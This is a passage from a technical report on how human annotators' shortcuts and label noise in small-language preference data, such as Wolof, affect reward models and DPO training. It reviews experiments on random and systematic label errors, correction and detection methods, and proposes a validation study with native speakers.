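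Real models are somewhere in between. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model trained in one language to improve a chatbot in another, and that model sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that much of the improvement from training on reasoning tasks carried over between languages, though less of it carried over to Swahili and Telugu. *Themis* (2026) describes earlier results for multilingual reward models as ranging from strong interference between languages to positive transfer.

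If useful preferences carry over between languages, false ones presumably can too. Languages with no labels of their own would be the most exposed. For example, a developer might use a reward model influenced by bad Wolof labels to score answers in Pulaar, another language of Senegal. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports experiments with a procedure that could spread the error further. A reward model scored four answers to each translated prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. If the reward model were faulty, errors from one language would end up in another language's training labels. No study found so far has traced such an error from one annotator into a second language.

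### Why the developer's own test can miss it

A developer usually tests a reward model on labels held back from the same pool, which makes random clicking fairly easy to notice. In the running example, even a model that always picks A can match only 68% of the labels if 40% of them are random, compared with 80% if all of them are honest.

Systematic errors are harder to recognise. When 40% of the labels come from the systematic shortcut, a model can match at most 52% of the test labels, and the developer may conclude that the answers are hard to tell apart. At 60%, a model that has learned the shortcut's preference scores 62% on the test, while one that agrees with the honest annotators scores 38%. The dominant annotator's taste had a similar advantage in the earlier example. If every label comes from the shortcut, the best possible score is 90%, higher than in an entirely honest pool.

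Even honest comparisons can't reveal every fault in a reward model's scores. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable between prompts or languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The models often picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online. One model chose correctly in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but when the team accepted every answer it scored above a fixed threshold, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed.

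## Training experiments with noisy and translated preferences

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random errors should weaken a learned preference, and errors leaning one way can reverse it. Researchers have tested parts of this by falsifying some labels in real preference data and training on the result. The experiments of this kind described below used English data and had a program choose the false labels, so the errors did not come from annotators taking shortcuts.

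### Labels swapped at random

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a small model, T5-Large, on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot dialogues. A much larger model, the "gold" judge, chose the better answer in each training pair, and the team then reversed between 5% and 50% of its choices. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the gold judge scored the trained model's answer above the original model's.

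The team created errors in three ways. It reversed labels at random, made errors more likely when two answers were close in quality, or added random amounts to the gold judge's scores before comparing them. At the same error rate, all three methods did similar harm. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

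None of these errors favoured a particular style, so the result provides little evidence about an annotator who always prefers stilted Wolof. Random reversal is still common in newer work, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it a standard protocol.

A developer could easily miss random errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's English preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of pairs. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% it fell by 4.5. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were swapped, compared with about 33% for the larger model. Both results fit the formula.

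Many decisions also changed despite the small loss of accuracy. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model chose differently from its cleanly trained version on 20% of test pairs. Wu then had reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the clean reward model rated the chosen answers no better than random picks. The faulty model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from.

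Wu could measure the damage only because the test labels contained no planted errors, unlike test labels held back from a compromised pool.

### Errors with a pattern

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic labelling errors. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two versions of the same Anthropic data. In one version they reversed labels at random, and in the other they reversed labels based on answer length, which created a false preference for short answers. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly under three training methods.

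| Method and type of error | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

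Ordinary DPO lost almost nothing when 20% of labels were reversed at random, but it lost nine points when 20% were reversed by length. It did worse with 10% reversed by length than with 20% or 30%, so the individual figures are imprecise.

Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed to withstand bad labels, worked well against random errors but did worse than guessing once 20% of labels were reversed based on response length. GAPO, the team's own method, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would flip with a small change in the model. It held up best until 40% of labels were reversed based on length, when it did no better than ordinary DPO.

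Errors also did more harm on close calls than on clear pairs. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the clearest difference or the closest calls. The smaller reward model then disagreed with the clean one on 23% of test pairs after the swaps on clear pairs, and on 40% after the swaps on close calls, almost as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random. An annotator who reads translations probably makes most of her errors on close calls.

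Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences. Applying a consistent shift to the grades left average accuracy on an English benchmark between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for unaltered labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. A consistent shift probably changes how strong a preference looks more often than it changes which answer wins, so it may matter little if one vendor's annotators say "much better" where another's say "slightly better".

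### What a corrected loss can recover

Some training methods try to undo the effect of false labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which assumes that each label has the same known chance ε of being reversed:

Corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the label reversed] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

With many labels on the same pair, this is equivalent to replacing the observed rate q, the share of labels that favour A, with

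Corrected rate = (q − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

In the running example, honest annotators prefer A 80% of the time, and the systematic shortcut picks A 10% of the time. Random clicking on 40% of labels has the same effect as reversing 20% of honest ones, so a developer who suspects this would set ε to 0.2, or to 0.3 if 60% of the labels are suspect.

| False labels | Observed preference for A | Corrected preference for A |
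|---|---|---|
| 40% random | 68% | 80% |
| 60% random | 62% | 80% |
| 40% systematic | 52% | 53% |
| 60% systematic | 38% | 20% |

The correction works perfectly against random clicking but has almost no effect on the systematic shortcut at 40%. At 60%, it strengthens the reversed preference.

Overestimating ε can also harm training. If every label is honest and the developer sets ε to 0.25, the corrected preference for A is 110%. No score gap can produce that probability, so training would keep widening the gap until something else stopped it.

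*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that label-flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real data. If three annotators share the work equally and one clicks at random, the effect is equivalent to reversing 17% of honest labels. The figure rises to 33% with two random clickers and 50% with three, and at 50% the formula divides by zero.

Estimates of the noise rate vary widely even for well-known English datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software that flagged as suspicious 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and 39% of those in Anthropic's human-labelled data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked UltraFeedback with an independent reward model, which preferred the rejected answer in roughly 20% to 30% of pairs. The first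 team counted single answers and the second counted pairs, and neither could separate errors from differences in taste.

### Finding the individual bad labels

Newer methods estimate which individual labels are unreliable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses each comparison's features to estimate the chance that its label was reversed. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight between 0 and 1. They first train with ordinary DPO, then lower the weight of labels that strongly contradict the trained model and train again. A weight of 1 keeps a label, 0.5 removes its influence and 0 reverses it. When they reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, the resulting chatbot's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose, and the chatbot outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

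One label per comparison still says little about whether that label is false. Suppose somebody knows the true score gap exactly and thinks a reversed label as likely as an honest one. Luo and colleagues prove that this person's lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

Error = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(size of the gap))

If honest annotators prefer A 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39 and the error rate is 20%. Finding every reversed label among 5,000 comparisons would require gaps of about log 5,000, or 8.5. With gaps that large, honest annotators would choose the worse answer only about once in 5,000 judgements, which is far more consistent than people are.

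The method can cope with systematic errors if the first round of training gets the overall direction of preferences right. In the example with 60% systematic errors, the first round would learn the wrong preference on that kind of comparison. The next round could then treat the honest labels as mistakes and reverse them.

Filtering has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the gold judge was confident. This helped with two of their three kinds of error, even when it removed over half the data. It did not help with random reversals, which were equally common among confident and doubtful pairs. Real projects have no gold judge. Pan and colleagues' method drops labels that conflict with the labels on similar answers, but if one annotator made most of the labels, what counts as a conflict would depend on her habits.

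Djuhera and colleagues filtered five open datasets using the independent reward model and other quality scores. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results. A developer working on Wolof could copy the procedure only with a reward model that judges Wolof well. A filter that dropped close comparisons might also remove most of those in which the choice depends on idiom.

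Giving some pairs less weight recovers only part of the performance lost to noisy labels. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a larger model, on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels reversed at random. GAPO's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 27.8%, compared with 35.7% on unaltered data. In a separate analysis, also with 20% of labels reversed, GAPO's lowest-weighted fifth of pairs contained 30% reversed labels. Most pairs in that fifth therefore had their original labels, so treating a low weight as evidence of cheating would usually be wrong.

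For a small pool with annotator codes, it would be simpler to estimate one error rate per person from gold questions written by a trusted outsider. The developer could then apply the correction to each annotator's labels and drop anyone whose rate was near 50%. But with 50 questions, the developer could estimate an accuracy of 80% only to within about 11 percentage points. An annotator who is accurate on facts but wrong on idiom also needs a separate rate for each.

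### Native preferences in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison of native and translated preferences. Nine language models answered 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10. The team then used DPO to train four smaller models to prefer the highest-rated answer to the lowest-rated one.

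For comparison, the team trained the same models on translations of two English datasets with model-generated preferences, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and on the human preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference. Each model then answered 150 test questions per language, and GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10 by comparing them with reference answers. The table averages the scores of the four models.

| Preferences used in training | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
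|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 4.18 | 5.35 | not tested |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | not tested | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| CARE | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

Training on CARE gave the best average in every language, although some of the other datasets were several times larger. But CARE's training and test questions both concerned culture and came from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. HelpSteer3-Preference also contains human judgements, and training on it lowered the average in both languages tested. The subject of the questions may therefore explain more of CARE's lead than the use of native speakers.

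In Arabic, training on translated UltraFeedback improved all four models, with an average gain about three-quarters of CARE's. GPT-4o's scores for these models may be too high, because an earlier model from the same company labelled UltraFeedback. Even so, training on preferences that no Arabic speaker had made was clearly better than no preference training.

CARE also relied on very small pools. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did the main rating, so the effective number of annotators for Arabic cannot exceed two. As a check, other native speakers, including just one for Arabic, rated the answers to 75 questions each. Agreement was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

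Preferences helped least where a model started with little knowledge. On the Japanese questions, CARE preferences raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 2.63 to 3.11. A version of the model with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69 without CARE preferences and 6.01 with them. For Wolof, too, a developer might gain more from additional text than from better preference labels.

### Post-editing as a preference

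In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) took preferences from post-editing, treating each corrected translation as the chosen answer and the raw machine translation as the rejected one. Their training data had 100 pairs translated from English into each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Annotators did not have to compare two answers, because each correction implied a preference.

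They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and with their own variant, which also considers the ratio between the two answers' log-probabilities. The variant was meant to compensate for models splitting some languages into more tokens than others. The model trained with the variant ranked the edited version higher more often than the DPO model did, by 16% on average, and English was the only reported exception. Vietnamese gained most. The separation between edited and raw text also tended to increase more in languages where the editors had changed more.

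The method depends on editors changing the machine translations. In one German example from the paper, the edited sentence is identical to the machine translation. A model can learn nothing from such a pair, and a pool of annotators who submit nearly untouched translations would produce many of them.

In a small language, pairs like these might be more useful as gold questions. One trusted Wolof speaker could correct 50 machine translations whose meaning is right but whose wording is stilted, and the developer could use the pairs to catch annotators who read only translations.

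### Benchmarks made by translation

Most multilingual tests of reward models can't detect this problem. M-RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. *CroCo* (2026) explains that the benchmark's prompts and answers are translations into 23 languages, so the test mostly measures whether a model can recognise the better content after translation. A reward model trained on labels from someone who judged only translations could do well on it and still prefer stilted Wolof.

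Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) report in *MR3* that Qwen3-8B, a general chatbot, averaged 86.6% on the benchmark across the 23 languages and 88.8% on the English original. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 84.5% and 88.0%. These averages don't show how far accuracy falls in the weakest languages.

Anugraha and colleagues then trained reward models for 72 languages on 100,000 examples. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the explanations and verdicts that the reward models learned to imitate, and the team discarded any example on which its verdict didn't match the known answer. The reward models outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual benchmarks, despite being as small as a ninth of its size. In a study with 20 annotators and 12 languages, people often preferred the new models' explanations to those of other reward models, even in very small languages absent from the training data.

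### When synthetic preferences help

Openly synthetic preferences can improve chatbots in many languages, and for some languages they may be all a developer can afford. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) carried preferences learned in English over to other languages and improved answers in every language tested. One variant depended heavily on how well the model already handled the language, which makes it less promising for Wolof. The prompt's language can also affect results. *CroCo* paired chosen and rejected answers in different languages. Writing the prompt in the rejected answer's language lowered performance in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

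Even if chatbot labels can be this useful, it matters when an annotator secretly copies them. The buyer is paying a person for something a program could do for almost nothing. More importantly, the buyer also uses the annotator's labels to check the chatbot.

In the earlier Wolof example, the honest annotator agreed with a weak chatbot on only 60.5% of comparisons. If a developer openly used that chatbot's labels and asked her to judge a sample, the mismatch would give the developer a reason to investigate. An annotator who secretly copied the same chatbot would agree with it every time, and the developer would conclude that the chatbot's labels were excellent.

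A developer who knows which model produced the labels can also avoid using that model as a judge, compare it with others, or remove its labels when a better model appears. When annotators secretly copy a model's labels, nobody knows which ones to remove. Openly synthetic labels can still be wrong, so developers need some honest human judgements to test them, but far fewer than a whole training set.

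### The experiment nobody has run

No study found so far has deliberately added known shortcuts to a real small-language labelling pool, trained a reward model on the labels and asked independent native speakers to judge the resulting chatbot. Basque would suit a first trial because the Basque arena has attracted well over a thousand speakers. A Wolof trial could follow with a smaller panel.

Five fluent speakers could each judge the same 2,000 comparisons under supervision and without tools, and their majority choices would be the honest labels. Another speaker would judge the same comparisons from English translations alone, a chatbot would label them all, and a program would choose at random. Replacing 20%, 40% or 60% of the honest labels with those from one shortcut at a time would give nine falsified datasets to compare with the honest one.

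The researchers would train a reward model and a chatbot on each dataset, repeating the training to measure how much results vary by chance. Native speakers from outside the pool would then compare each of the nine chatbots' answers with those of the chatbot trained on honest labels, without knowing which was which. With 400 comparisons per chatbot, the win rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. The native speakers should score facts and idiom separately, since labelling from translations may harm only one of them.

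A second team, not told which labels were false, could try to find them in the datasets using agreement scores, gold questions and the weighting methods above. This would test the detection methods on actual translated judgements instead of random reversals.

The supervised speakers should judge some comparisons twice, because asking them to explain earlier choices is unreliable. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between chatbot answers, and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 9% of these swaps and otherwise justified the swapped answer as usual. So an honest annotator might defend a choice she never made, and a fluent explanation from a suspected cheat is little evidence.

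The whole trial needs about 15,600 human judgements. At twelve minutes each and $15 an hour, they would cost roughly $47,000, plus supervision and computing. That is about a tenth of the price Lambert gives for a small preference-data contract.
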